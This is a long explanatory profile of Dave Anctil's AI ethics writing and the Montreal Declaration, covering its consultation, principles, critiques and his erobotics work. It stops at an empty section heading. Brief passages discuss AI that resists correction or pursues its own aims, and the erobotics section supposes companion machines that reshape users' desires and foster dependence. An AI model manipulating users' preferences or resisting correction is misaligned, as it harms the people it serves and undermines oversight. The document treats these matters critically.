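# Dave Anctil on AI ethics and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

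## Who is Dave Anctil, and what has he written about AI?

Dave Anctil is a Quebec philosopher who teaches philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) at Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf in Montreal. He trained in political philosophy, and until about 2013 he published mainly on republicanism, war and Quebec's place in Canada. Since 2019 he has written and lectured on AI in French and English. He first covered intimate relations between people and machines, then AI in colleges and universities, and most recently the power of technology companies. In 2019 and 2023 he referred readers to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, ten ethical principles that came out of a public consultation under the Université de Montréal in 2017 and 2018.

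### Training and teaching

Anctil wrote both of his theses in political philosophy. His master's thesis (Université de Montréal, 2003) was about political liberty in the work of Hannah Arendt. His doctoral thesis (Université de Montréal and Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, 2008) was about liberty and the democratisation of military affairs from Machiavelli to Rousseau. The librarians of Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf list both theses in their *Bibliographie Dave Anctil* (2022). He also worked as a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer at the Université de Montréal and the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), according to the biography at the end of his *L'éducation supérieure à l'ère de l'IA générative* (2023).

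Anctil teaches at a level that has no exact counterpart outside Quebec. Students there finish secondary school after eleven years and normally spend two years in a pre-university programme at a college before entering university. Others take a three-year technical programme that prepares them for a job. The public colleges are known by the acronym cégep; Brébeuf is a private college that teaches at the same level. Philosophy is compulsory in the French-language colleges, which partly explains why one of them employs a specialist in Machiavelli and Arendt. In a note to the 2023 article, Anctil wrote that he taught only in pre-university programmes and at university, so he declined to judge what AI means for primary schools, secondary schools or the technical programmes.

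Anctil most likely joined Brébeuf in 2010 and began teaching AI some eight or nine years later. In an undated profile at The Conversation, a news site for which academics write, he says he has taught philosophy and AI at the college since 2010. But in *Let's Talk About Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2019 interview for a Brébeuf blog, Otis asked him about the difficulties of teaching AI, and he replied that he had "just started". The course was called "Penser l'intelligence artificielle" (roughly, "Thinking about artificial intelligence").

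Anctil is probably still a professor of philosophy at Brébeuf, though the evidence for this is almost three years old. *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT* (Marchildon, Boine et al., 2024), a report he co-wrote with ten others, listed him in that position in January 2024. The next dated record of him is from October 2025, in Cégep Garneau's *Penser l'artifice* (2025), the programme of a philosophy week in Quebec City. It gives his name and lecture abstract but no employer.

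According to his 2023 biography, Anctil also works outside the classroom as an ethicist, populariser and expert consultant for Canadian organisations and news media on the ethical and psychosocial questions that AI raises. His profile at The Conversation also lists a philosophical project with UQAM's media school on the epistemology of "intelligent" objects, meaning what they can know and what people can know through them.

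### OBVIA

The other institution listed beside Anctil's name is OBVIA (now written Obvia), the Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, a research network on the social effects of AI and digital technology. It has close ties to Université Laval in Quebec City, where its general director, Lyse Langlois, is a professor of industrial relations. According to Université Laval's *Une exposition pour réfléchir aux impacts de l'intelligence artificielle au quotidien* (2025), the network includes nearly 300 researchers from several universities.

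Public money pays for at least part of the work. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research-funding body, supported the January 2024 report and the study by Paquelin and Tendeng (2025) in *Regards croisés sur l'intelligence artificielle à l'Université Laval*. Obvia carried out that study on commission to learn how Laval's researchers use AI tools. Obvia also funds research, and announced $837,000 for seven new projects in the fifth round of its calls for proposals.

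Obvia's members work in seven thematic groups, which its *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists as ethics, governance and democracy; health; work and employment; arts and media; education; law and cybersecurity; and the ecological side of digital technology. They produce scholarship and advise government. In early 2023, the ethics group was helping Quebec's ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology with a framework for responsible AI in public administration. In October 2025, Saba and Langlois presented the network's views to a government consultation in *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

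Anctil describes himself as an "affiliated researcher" at Obvia, but the network's website uses the labels "regular" and "associate" research member, so his exact standing is unclear. In either case, people hold the affiliation alongside a job. Most of the people who wrote the January 2024 report worked or studied elsewhere, in universities, colleges and, in one case, a ministry. As an example of what membership involves, the main item on one associate member's page is a webinar presenting a systematic literature review on the risks of AI in education. Anctil's visible output consists of his contribution to the 2024 report and a lecture in a series that Obvia runs with the Centre de recherche en éthique, an ethics research centre at the Université de Montréal. In 2023 he also announced that he would soon join Obvia's teams in studying the losses and risks that AI brings.

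### From republican theory to robots

In his twenties and thirties, Anctil wrote about republicanism, a theory of freedom whose best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. The theory holds that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. In *Petites nations et républicanisme*, Anctil (2003) applied this idea to nations that have no state of their own.

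Using Quebec as his example, Anctil argued that a liberal can be satisfied when the federal state grants Quebecers language rights, even if it keeps the power to suspend those rights in a crisis or annul them when it thinks they conflict with individual rights. On liberal premises, even an empire or a gentle foreign tyranny could be just if it respected individual rights. A republican has to object, because such rights depend on the goodwill of a stronger party. Anctil concluded that self-government is necessary for liberty, though not sufficient, and that citizens must keep watch over their rights and not leave the job to the law. The argument doesn't mention technology, but his later complaints about companies that escape democratic control follow the same pattern.

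Between 2002 and 2009, Anctil published 25 pieces as sole author in *L'Action nationale*, a Quebec review. Ten were book reviews, and the rest covered Afghanistan, Barack Obama, Canadian oil interests and the case for a Quebec republic. In 2009, he and the philosopher Alice Le Goff introduced a journal issue on neo-republicanism. He also wrote or co-wrote college textbooks on political ideologies and political regimes, and worked on editions of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, Rousseau's *Social Contract* and Mill's *On Liberty*. He then published very little, and Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf lists only one item by him for 2014 to 2018, a dictionary entry on the Quebec philosopher Michel Seymour.

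Anctil's publications resume with work about machines, but by his own account his interest began much earlier. He told Otis that, as an ethicist and political scientist, he had closely studied military intelligent systems for about 15 years, which would date the interest to the time of his doctoral work. More recently he had worked "as a cognitive scientist" in AI and in social robotics, which deals with machines made to interact with people, and he had just contributed to an experimental study of digital sexuality. "But I am no computer scientist!" he added, although he thought he understood the technology well enough and had a few programming projects of his own. He could contribute a background in ethics, law, politics and the cognitive sciences.

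The college's list supports part of this account. Much of his early work is about war, from his doctoral thesis to essays on Afghanistan and on the reasons for going to war. A 2012 review essay on human evolution and the origins of hierarchy goes beyond political theory and may be an early step towards the cognitive sciences. But no title before 2020 mentions AI, robots or autonomous weapons, so the 15 years of work on military systems either went unpublished or is part of his general writing on war. This doesn't count against him as a philosopher of AI, but it does affect how much weight to give his views on technical questions, such as how close language models come to human reasoning, where he relies on other people's experiments.

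### The texts on AI

In order of date, these are the main texts and lectures in which Anctil deals with AI:

- 2019: the interview with Otis, in English. It consists of seven questions with informal answers, on everything from deep learning to jobs and an arms race with China.
- July 2019: Dubé and Anctil, in *Beyond sex robots* (2019), a short popular article that first appeared in The Conversation. Simon Dubé was then a doctoral student at Concordia University in Montreal, and the two had just organised a first colloquium on "erobotics", their name for the study of erotic interaction between people and machines.
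- October 2020: Dubé and Anctil (2020), in *Foundations of Erobotics*, a 29-page academic article in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* that sets out the proposed field.
- July 2021: Dubé and Anctil (2021), in *Erobots and Erobotics*, a chapter for an encyclopedia of sexuality and gender.
- Spring and summer 2023: Anctil on higher education and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), in *Pédagogie collégiale*, a French-language journal for college teachers. The article is part explanation of the technology, part advice to colleges and part polemic.
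- January 2024: the report by Marchildon and colleagues, in French, which reviews the issues that generative AI raises and ends with seven proposals for action.
- 27 October 2025: "Robopolis (4)", a public lecture at Cégep Garneau on political power from Hobbes to AI.

Dubé and Anctil also wrote a 2020 magazine piece about sex in space and, with a third author, a 2022 article on erobots as research tools. An earlier or parallel "Robopolis" lecture, which Obvia lists without a date, was a prologue to a political philosophy of AI. The number four in the 2025 title suggests that Anctil has been working on this theme for some time, perhaps towards a longer work.

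These items vary greatly in how much they show about what Anctil himself thinks. Only the 2023 article is a full-length text on AI that he wrote alone (the "we" he uses through most of it is a French academic convention). The interview is also in his own words, but it consists of quick answers to someone else's questions, from well before ChatGPT. For the 2025 lecture, only a three-sentence abstract in a programme is available, which is enough to establish what he meant to argue but far too short to show how he argued it.

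He has almost certainly said more in public than this. In 2022 Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf called him a regular contributor to The Conversation, and his 2023 biography mentions work for the news media. Those contributions could well add to or complicate this account of the years after ChatGPT, which now relies mostly on a single article.

Anctil wrote the remaining texts with others. Dubé is the first author of everything on erobotics, and the opinions there belong to both men. Anctil's contribution to the 2024 report is harder to identify, because he is fourth of eleven authors, after the philosopher Allison Marchildon, the legal scholar Claire Boine and the philosophy teacher Andréane Sabourin Laflamme, and the author list doesn't show who wrote which chapter.

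One passage in the first chapter does point to Anctil. Marchildon and colleagues say there that the new models can write code, solve mathematical and scientific problems, and produce work "in most technical or non-technical fields". Anctil had used nearly the same sentence in a 2023 article, with the items in the same order. Both texts also misspell the surname of Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of a well-known Microsoft study of the language model GPT-4, as "Bubek". Anctil probably drafted the passage, or else his colleagues took it from his article. That is a reason to see his influence in the technical part of the report, but not to credit him personally with its proposals on law and governance.

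## What is the Montreal Declaration, and what was Anctil's part in it?

The Montreal Declaration is a statement of ten ethical principles that organisations and individuals can sign, but it isn't law. Anctil has recommended it to readers, but no document shows that he helped to write it.

### From seven values to ten principles

The project began at a forum on socially responsible AI, which the Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec held in Montreal on 2 and 3 November 2017. The organisers ended the forum by presenting a preliminary declaration based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Nine people had drafted it, including Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist there and a pioneer of deep learning. According to the interim report that the Déclaration de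 Montréal (2018) team published in June, the drafters deliberately kept it simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret it and add to it.

Dilhac started the project and headed its drafting committee, according to *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the first part of the final report. The OECD's profile of him, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, also lists him as chair of the scientific committee. He ran the consultation with Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design.

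The team called its method "co-construction". Over three months in early 2018, it held about fifteen workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and interested parties. Some were three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries, open to anyone, and others lasted a full day. At a café, six to ten people discussed an invented case set in Quebec in 2025. They then wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020, announcing something Quebec had done to prevent the problem in the case.

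One of the eighteen cases concerns a judge. In autumn 2025, Sylvia, who is 29, finds out that her partner Jean has cheated on her and takes revenge by hacking his connected fridge. The fridge sends his grocery list to a shop and normally allows for his severe peanut allergy. After the hack it doesn't, and Jean ends up in hospital. When Sylvia comes up for sentencing, an algorithm puts the chance that she will reoffend within two years at 80% and recommends two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The algorithm considers her past (she had already hacked her mother's pill dispenser and the neighbourhood's security cameras) and things that can change, such as her job, relationships and remorse, then compares her with many similar offenders.

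The judge can follow this advice or put Sylvia on probation, on condition that she joins a rehabilitation programme. The algorithm can't take the programme into account because it is so new that there is no data on it. The judge likes social innovation and chooses probation, with two and a half years of monitoring, a legal job and some work in cybersecurity.

The story ends before anyone knows whether Sylvia reoffends, so participants had to discuss the judge's decision without knowing the outcome. That is a good way to separate the right to decide from the accuracy of the prediction. But the case also makes the judge's decision easier to defend, because the judge has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. A judge who ignored a sound prediction out of prejudice would have been a harder test of the idea that a human being should have the last word.

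Another case was about a logistics company that might cut a third of its jobs because of AI. In the discussion Dilhac and Abrassart describe, the group complained that a few technology giants had too much power and that talk of urgency left no time for democratic debate. The group's front page announced a government committee with a $2 billion insurance fund, paid for from AI productivity gains, and an agreement with colleges and universities to update their programmes faster. The group consisted of nearly ten researchers and other specialists and one citizen from an earlier library workshop, so at least some of the "citizen deliberation" was mostly deliberation among specialists.

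Across the workshops, participants most often prioritised responsibility, followed by autonomy and privacy. Most wanted AI to remain a tool, and a large majority wanted to prevent monopolies. They also raised matters the seven values didn't cover well. Concerns about bias and inequality led the organisers to split justice into diversity and equity. Participants' comments also suggested principles of prudence, environmental sustainability and explainability, meaning that people can understand how an algorithm reached a decision. The drafters gave prudence and sustainability their own headings and put explainability under democratic participation. They also added solidarity and removed the separate heading for knowledge.

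In the autumn the team held a workshop in Paris with 26 people, a discussion with representatives of the cultural sector and a policy-writing exercise for eleven students. The full report, *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018), came out in December.

### The ten principles

The final text, the Déclaration de Montréal (2018), has these ten principles, each with between four and ten more specific clauses:

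1. **Well-being:** AI should increase the well-being of all sentient beings.
2. **Respect for autonomy:** AI should respect people's autonomy and give them more control over their lives and surroundings.
3. **Protection of privacy and intimacy:** AI and systems that collect personal data must not intrude on private life.
4. **Solidarity:** AI must be compatible with bonds of solidarity between people and between generations.
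5. **Democratic participation:** AI systems must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control.
6. **Equity:** AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. **Inclusion of diversity:** AI must be compatible with social and cultural diversity and must not narrow people's choices in life.
8. **Prudence:** everyone who develops AI must anticipate its harmful consequences as far as possible and take steps to avoid them.
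9. **Responsibility:** AI must not lessen human responsibility when someone has to make a decision.
10. **Sustainable development:** AI must be compatible with strong ecological sustainability.

Readers are supposed to interpret the principles together, so that each limits the others. Their order isn't a ranking, but readers may give one principle more weight than another depending on the circumstances. The drafters also said the text was open to revision as the technology changes.

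### The clauses on power and control

The equity principle requires AI development to help eliminate relations of domination between people and groups based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. This is close to the republican theory of freedom that Anctil defended in 2003. But the language of domination is common among political philosophers, so it doesn't indicate who wrote the clause.

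The clause on monopolies, which comes under diversity, requires a variety of AI systems for each type of service, so that de facto monopolies don't form and harm individual liberties. A market shared by four or five very large companies would probably satisfy it, even if those companies had great power over politics or their users.

The principle of democratic participation has the most clauses. It says that public authorities and the parties concerned must always have access to an algorithm's code to check it, even when the code is private. Citizens should be able to deliberate on the aims and limits of public systems that greatly affect their lives, and should have the skills to do so. Anyone affected by an important decision should get reasons in plain language, similar to those they would expect from a human being. Access to code would be of limited use for checking a neural network,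 because the network's behaviour depends mostly on the numerical values it acquires in training.

The Montreal Declaration requires that human beings always make the decision to kill, and it forbids them to transfer responsibility for that decision to an AI system. It does not ban autonomous weapons as such, or other military uses of AI.

The other clauses on responsibility are harder to reconcile. Only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations, and a human being should make the final decision wherever someone's life, quality of life or reputation is at stake. People who authorise an AI system to commit a crime, or negligently let it do so, are responsible for that crime. But if a reliable system causes harm in normal use, it isn't reasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. AI can therefore do harm for which nobody is at fault.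 Some students in the autumn exercise proposed a no-fault scheme that would make either the state or the companies that develop the systems liable for accidents. The organisers thought this needed deeper analysis and didn't adopt it.

The Declaration's principle of prudence covers both misuse and reliability. If misuse of a system would very probably endanger public safety or health, it is prudent to restrict access to its algorithm. Before any system goes on the market, even free of charge, it must meet strict criteria for reliability, security and integrity in tests open to public authorities. Citizens had worried about both problems, according to the Déclaration de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018). They feared, for example, that insurers would get hold of medical files and that people would trust a diagnostic program or a driverless lorry too much. The glossary defines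 reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, so a diagnostic program could be wrong almost half the time and still count as reliable.

The Declaration has no clause on AI escaping human control. The nearest one requires that people be able to verify at all times that AI systems do what their makers programmed them to do and what their users use them for. That would help to catch malfunctions and hidden purposes, but nothing in the Declaration specifically addresses a system that resists correction or pursues its own aims. The organisers touched on the idea in the interim report, where they wrote that AI cannot reflect on the ends of social life, and that if it could, humanity would have a far more important problem than its present ones. They didn't take the idea further, and confined themselves to the world they could foresee in the short and medium term.

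### Did Anctil help to write it?

The documents give no sign that Anctil helped produce the Declaration. The final text credits a scientific team of 18 people, including Dilhac, Bengio and Lyse Langlois, who later became OBVIA's general director. Anctil isn't among them, and he wasn't one of the nine people who drafted the preliminary version. Dilhac and Abrassart don't include him in their lists of workshop facilitators, consulted experts, researchers and managers. The part on autumn 2018 doesn't credit him as an author or collaborator either.

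It is harder to tell whether he took part in the consultation. Anctil is not on the list of workshop participants in either the interim or the final report, but this is weak evidence, because both lists include only people who agreed to be named. The final list has about 220 names, although more than 500 people took part. Other people answered an online questionnaire or sent in a written submission.

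It is also unknown whether he has signed the Declaration. Individuals can sign as citizens through its *I sign the Declaration* page, which links to separate lists of citizens and organisations. A signature would show only that he supports the text.

Anctil has institutional connections with the people who wrote the Declaration. Langlois directs the network Anctil is affiliated with, and the OECD profile lists Dilhac as the network's director of deliberation. Anctil and Dilhac both earned doctorates in political philosophy at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. These connections could explain why Anctil knows the Declaration, but they aren't evidence that he worked on it or that he and Dilhac have worked together.

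### How Anctil has used it

Anctil has cited the Declaration as a reader. When Otis asked him in 2019 for the main ethical factors in AI, he said they were "well known" and mentioned beneficial and unbiased systems with democratic goals, protection for workers and limits on the use of AI in war. He then referred readers to the Declaration, saying "It's all there."

That is roughly right for the first two, since the equity principle includes clauses against discrimination and for decent working conditions. But on war the declaration has only the rule about the decision to kill, which leaves out most of what Anctil described elsewhere in the same interview, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and mass manipulation through social media. In June 2018 the organisers had listed autonomous weapons as a subject they still had to deal with.

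Anctil then offered a "personal, different take" on whether AI could help to protect humanity from itself. The Declaration's preamble is quite different in mood. It describes the first danger of AI as the illusion that we can master the future through calculation, and it calls government by algorithm an old dream. The two positions are compatible, since Anctil wanted machines to help with human decisions, not to rule. Still, he was asking what AI could do for politics at least as much as how politics should restrain AI.

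Two clauses also bear on his work with Dubé on erotic machines, though he didn't mention them in the interview. One requires developers to avoid creating dependence through machines that look human enough to be mistaken for people. Under the other, AI must not damage fulfilling emotional relationships between people and should help reduce isolation.

In his 2023 article on higher education, Anctil invoked four of the Declaration's values: autonomy, responsibility, well-being and inclusion. The consultation on the Declaration had covered education from the start. One of its three education cases described pupils wearing electronic wristbands so that a system called AlterEgo could measure their attention and recommend exercises to their teacher. But little of this discussion reached the final text, which has a clause on digital literacy and critical thinking and another against locking people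 into profiles based on their past, particularly in education. Anyone applying the Declaration to a college has to work out most of the details.

### Criticism and later use

The organisers themselves reported a good deal of criticism. People asked what the Declaration could change, whether it was a rather pointless academic exercise and whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics. Some thought that drawing up ethical rules for AI meant endorsing both AI and the idea that social questions are technical problems, and that it would be better to criticise AI instead. Others doubted that public institutions were able or willing to regulate such lucrative technologies.

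Dilhac and Abrassart accepted that these were fair questions and that earlier technologies had given people reasons for distrust. They could answer the charge of academic self-absorption by pointing out that they had opened the process to the public and published an account of how it worked. They answered the charge of endorsement by arguing that deploring the effects of technology will neither stop innovation nor change its course, so critics should join the democratic deliberation that allows society to keep control.

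This second answer isn't very convincing. If criticism can't change the course of innovation, it is unclear why voluntary principles would. Pressure for binding rules also usually starts with criticism. A better defence is that the consultation produced more than principles, because participants at every workshop table also asked for legislation, training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI.

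The Declaration has gained supporters since 2018. Its page *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* now lists 306 signatories, up from 277 in an older version. They include the City of Montreal, McGill University, Quebec's financial regulator and a public college, the Cégep du Vieux Montréal. At a roundtable described on the Declaration's website (Montreal Declaration, 2023), some of the scientists behind the text met Mexican researchers who wanted to apply it in the state of Jalisco. A playwright who had taken part in the consultation filmed the discussion for a play about responsible AI.

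None of this shows that signatories behave differently. In June 2024, the programme of an industry day, *Action IA* (2024), still included a talk on how to put the principles into practice. The most direct evidence on practice is Bretel's (2023) *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*. Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics, spent three months in Montreal studying the Declaration's effect on organisations that had signed it. He contacted nearly 150 of them and did about ten interviews on why they had signed and what they did about responsibility.

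Many signatories had only a distant connection with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics, often taking "responsibility" to mean ethics as a whole. Some had signed after experiences such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft. Bretel judged that AI organisations were still working out the ethical and legal problems that applied to them.

Their practices varied widely. One organisation in the social economy relied on an elected board and one vote per person. In another, the engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist who followed the project from design to market. According to a remark in the same interview, ethicists now regulate new technologies for longer and longer before the law catches up, because this is cheaper and more flexible for organisations. Critics had feared something very similar in 2018.

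Bretel didn't compare signatories with organisations that hadn't signed, so his study can't show whether signing made a difference. He concluded that the Declaration's concepts didn't need updating, even for generative AI, though its recommendations might. About ten willing signatories are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Dilhac was one of the three professors who supervised the study.

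## How capable and how dangerous does Anctil think AI is?

Anctil thinks AI is very capable. In 2023 he told college teachers that language models could already do most of the intellectual work they taught and marked. The dangers he describes come mostly from the people who own or use AI, such as dictators, armies and billionaires. He has written very little about AI that might escape human control.

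### Fears and hopes in 2019

When Otis asked whether AI would steal people's jobs, Anctil said that we live in by far the wealthiest period of history, but that most of the new wealth goes to the top 1% and billionaires control the world. He said the only thing that should really scare us was ecological collapse, then added the concentration of wealth. He excluded computers and robots "taking over". Because the question was about jobs, he may have meant machines taking over people's work rather than taking power from humanity. He gave no argument that either was unlikely.

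Anctil said that in a fair and just world he would be very concerned about AI and robots, but that ours has worse problems. The wording is slightly odd, since a powerful new technology probably does more harm in an unjust society than in a just one. He most likely meant only that a society without larger problems would have room to worry about AI.

The ranking doesn't work because the fears are connected. A company that replaces employees with software pays less in wages and keeps more for its shareholders, and few companies can afford to train the largest models. Anyone who fears concentrated wealth therefore has good reason to fear AI, even if robots never rebel. Training these models also takes a great deal of energy, as Marchildon and colleagues point out, so AI affects the climate too. Anctil partly allowed for this in 2019, when he said that citizens had to control new technologies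 through democratic decisions, ethics and law. By October 2025 he had linked the fears of AI and concentrated wealth himself. In the abstract of his lecture at Cégep Garneau, the billionaires who threaten democratic states are the heads of technology companies.

He was much more alarmed about war. When Otis asked whether an arms race with China was possible, Anctil said one had already begun. He was thinking of drones, "killer bots", cyberattacks and mass manipulation, which he called "scary new tools in the hands of dictators". China worried him most, because it had no democratic or judicial oversight and had the supercomputers to beat the Americans and Europeans.

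Anctil said "you can bet" there are many Chinese projects, but he didn't cite one, and he didn't discuss what the United States and its allies were building on their side of the race. Still, his answer makes it clearer that he feared what people would do with machines much more than what machines would do by themselves.

Anctil hoped AI could help protect humanity from itself because years of studying war, domination and genocide had given him a low opinion of how people make collective decisions. Since AI already helped with decisions in finance, science and medicine, he thought it might also help protect the environment and improve the economy, the courts and democratic institutions. He said he didn't know whether this could be done, but that "we must try."

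Better analysis would help where people decide badly out of ignorance. But many of the evils Anctil had studied happen because somebody gains from them, and good advice would only make a dictator more effective. His own answer about the arms race supports this. The most important question about his proposal is who would choose the goals of these helpful systems. He didn't say, though that is a lot to ask of a short interview.

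### How language models work

In his 2023 article, Anctil wanted teachers to stop thinking of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine. He explained that its ability comes entirely from the large language model behind the chat window, and that the same model can run many different applications.

Developers feed terabytes of data to a network of billions of artificial neurons. The network organises this material by itself into billions of objects and statistical relations between them, represented as mathematical vectors. The developers then use human feedback on the model's answers to correct it in line with their own aims. When someone types a request, the model interprets its meaning and context and predicts the best answer from what it has learned.

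Anctil concluded that such a model contains organised knowledge but no database of the works it was trained on. If a user asks for a poem in the style of Baudelaire, the model writes a new one from patterns in his poems and in writing about them. He thought human artists did much the same when they took inspiration from the masters. He also thought experts in literature or art get better results than beginners because their requests are more detailed, which makes the model more likely to predict what they want.

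The account is broadly right, but a network can memorise text without having a database. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that occur there many times, so the absence of stored copies doesn't guarantee that an output is original. Deep learning is also older than 2017, the date Anctil gives for it. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was introduced that year. In 2019 Anctil himself had given AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as an example of deep learning.

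He was careful about saying whether the models are intelligent. He pointed out that scientists don't agree on how to compare the intelligence of different species, and that some animals with very different minds equal or beat us at particular tasks. Language models are easier to compare with people in that they can take our tests, but their processes aren't biological and researchers have great difficulty interpreting the largest networks, which makes the comparison harder. The tests therefore measure how well a model performs a task, but not how it does so.

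Elsewhere in the article Anctil was less cautious. He wrote that the models understand language, generate their own cognitive processes and create works from their "own understanding" of earlier ones. Tests of performance can't establish any of that. If by "understanding" he meant only the ability to use language correctly, the claim is defensible, but he hasn't refuted the sceptics he was arguing with, who think the models merely repeat what humans have produced.

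### The "sparks" study

Anctil's main evidence was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023 after testing an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that it had a form of general intelligence and even showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Anctil quoted the passage and urged his readers to think about it. According to him, the study used dozens of standardised tests, and GPT-4 approached or exceeded human performance in every task measured.

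This makes the study sound more systematic than it was. Bubeck and colleagues used some standard tests but relied mostly on problems they made up. They asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a drawing of a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, and a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. New problems are useful because their answers are less likely to be in the training data. But the researchers chose the problems and judged many of the answers themselves, and they admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. They also found that GPT-4 was bad at planning ahead and made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

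The main objection is that outsiders couldn't check the results. OpenAI hadn't disclosed what was in the training data, so nobody else could tell how new the problems were for GPT-4. The public never got the version that Microsoft had tested. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which gave it a financial interest in the results.

Anctil mentioned none of this, though he called the conclusion provisional and said that independent laboratories were still evaluating GPT-4. He also claimed that dozens of laboratories had corroborated the conclusion. His only reference for this was an August 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, published seven months before GPT-4 came out. It could show that earlier models had gained abilities as they grew, but it couldn't confirm anything about GPT-4.

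Anctil claimed that, from 2023, people could hand over to AI most of the cognitive tasks that higher education teaches and assesses, including artistic creation, programming, strategic planning, and philosophical, mathematical and scientific reasoning. He cited OpenAI's technical report.

This was already a fair description of what students could get away with in 2023, when a model could write a passable essay on almost any subject. It was premature as a claim about dependable work, given the mistakes GPT-4 still made. The models of 2026 are so much stronger that the claim now looks cautious, at least for written work and calculation. AI is forcing cégep teachers to change how they assess students, according to La Presse Canadienne's *L'IA force les enseignants du cégep à modifier leurs méthodes d’évaluation* (2026).

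### "Instrumental intelligence"

The first chapter of the January 2024 report, which Anctil probably helped to write, discusses many of the same topics more cautiously. Its wording also matches his 2023 article in other places. Both texts describe Midjourney, an image generator, as an "independent laboratory", and both stress that language models aren't databases or search engines. His role in the chapter is still an inference, and the chapter represents the views of eleven people.

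Marchildon and colleagues attribute the progress of AI mainly to increases in computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable values in a network. When developers increase all three, a model improves at its original task and also acquires abilities that nobody planned. For example, several models trained to produce text learned some arithmetic and algebra. They call this emergence, by analogy with physics and biology, where many small local changes can add up until a whole system behaves differently.

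Researchers disagree about whether these changes are as sudden as they seem. If a test gives no marks for a nearly correct sum, a model that improves steadily will appear to learn addition suddenly.

Marchildon and colleagues use BIG-bench as a measure of progress. It is a set of more than 200 tasks that researchers from 132 institutions put together, with human results for comparison. They write that GPT-4 could solve these tasks at a human level, citing the Microsoft study and OpenAI's technical report. Citing OpenAI's report is a mistake, because OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results after discovering that parts of it had got into GPT-4's training data.

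Anctil had presented high test scores as a sign of how far machine cognition had come, but Marchildon and colleagues treat them as a reason to doubt the tests. In their view, the tests seem to measure "instrumental intelligence" more than what is distinctive about human intelligence and knowledge. They don't define the term, but they appear to mean skill at completing well-specified tasks. They also describe AGI as a goal that researchers set in 1956 and still hadn't reached.

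There is a good argument for their doubts. The people who design such tests don't fully understand the human mind, and they don't design the tests for other kinds of intelligence. Someone who passes a medical exam usually has many abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is frightened, but a model that passes may lack them. However, if critics discount every test once a machine has passed it, no result can count as evidence of machine intelligence. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what a machine would need to do, and Marchildon and colleagues don't.

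### Erobotics

Anctil's work with Simon Dubé deals with machines that could change people's lives without being generally intelligent. They define an "erobot" as any artificial erotic agent, including sex robots, chatbots and characters in virtual reality. In their 2019 article for The Conversation, they proposed to study what relationships people will form with erobots, how these will affect people's desires and their relationships with each other, and what rules society should make.

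In their 2020 paper, Dubé and Anctil turned this into a theory. People learn what they desire partly from rewarding experiences. A machine that gives pleasure and adapts to its user could therefore shape that user's later preferences, particularly if it provides their first sexual experiences. People shape the machines in turn, because the machines learn from their users, and developers are more likely to keep features users like. Dubé and Anctil compare this process to natural selection.

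To illustrate, they imagined Nimani, an artificial partner that could appear on a phone, in virtual reality and in a robot body, copy itself without limit and learn from all its users at once. This was all hypothetical, and they acknowledged that there was little evidence, partly because advanced erobots were expensive or unavailable.

They report that supporters of erobots hope for wider access to intimacy, better sex education, help for people with trauma or a fear of intimacy, and standardised tools for research. Critics expect harmful sexual norms, compulsive use, damage to human relationships, manipulation and loss of privacy. Critics also think erobots could increase child abuse, while supporters think they could prevent it. The best argument for the field is that only research can settle such a disagreement.

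Dubé and Anctil aren't neutral, however. They want erobotics to be "positive" about both sexuality and technology, and to bring universities together with the private sector. Anctil's profile at The Conversation defines erobotics as the study of "beneficial" erotic machines. Researchers who start with these aims may find it hard to conclude that a product shouldn't exist.

This work is in some tension with the Montreal Declaration, which warns against machines whose human appearance causes confusion or dependence. Confusion is the smaller problem, because people who choose an artificial partner normally know that it is artificial, and erobots don't have to look human. Dependence is a harder problem, because attachment is much of what makes an artificial partner attractive.

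Dependence may not even require a human appearance. Bruni (2026), in *Artificial companions shape embodied desire and human attraction*, argues that a companion's memory of past conversations and its adaptive replies can lead users to rely on it for recognition and for managing their emotions. If so, a plain text chatbot could create dependence, and rules about appearance would do little to prevent it. Bruni's article is theoretical, so it does not establish how often this happens.

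Dubé and Anctil's own remedy was better design. They recommended the principles of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, under which a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell wanted people to keep control of very capable machines. But the principles fit erobots badly because, on Dubé and Anctil's theory, an erobot changes the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. For example, it could teach its user to want nobody else and then satisfy that user very well.

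### Superintelligence, extinction and a pause

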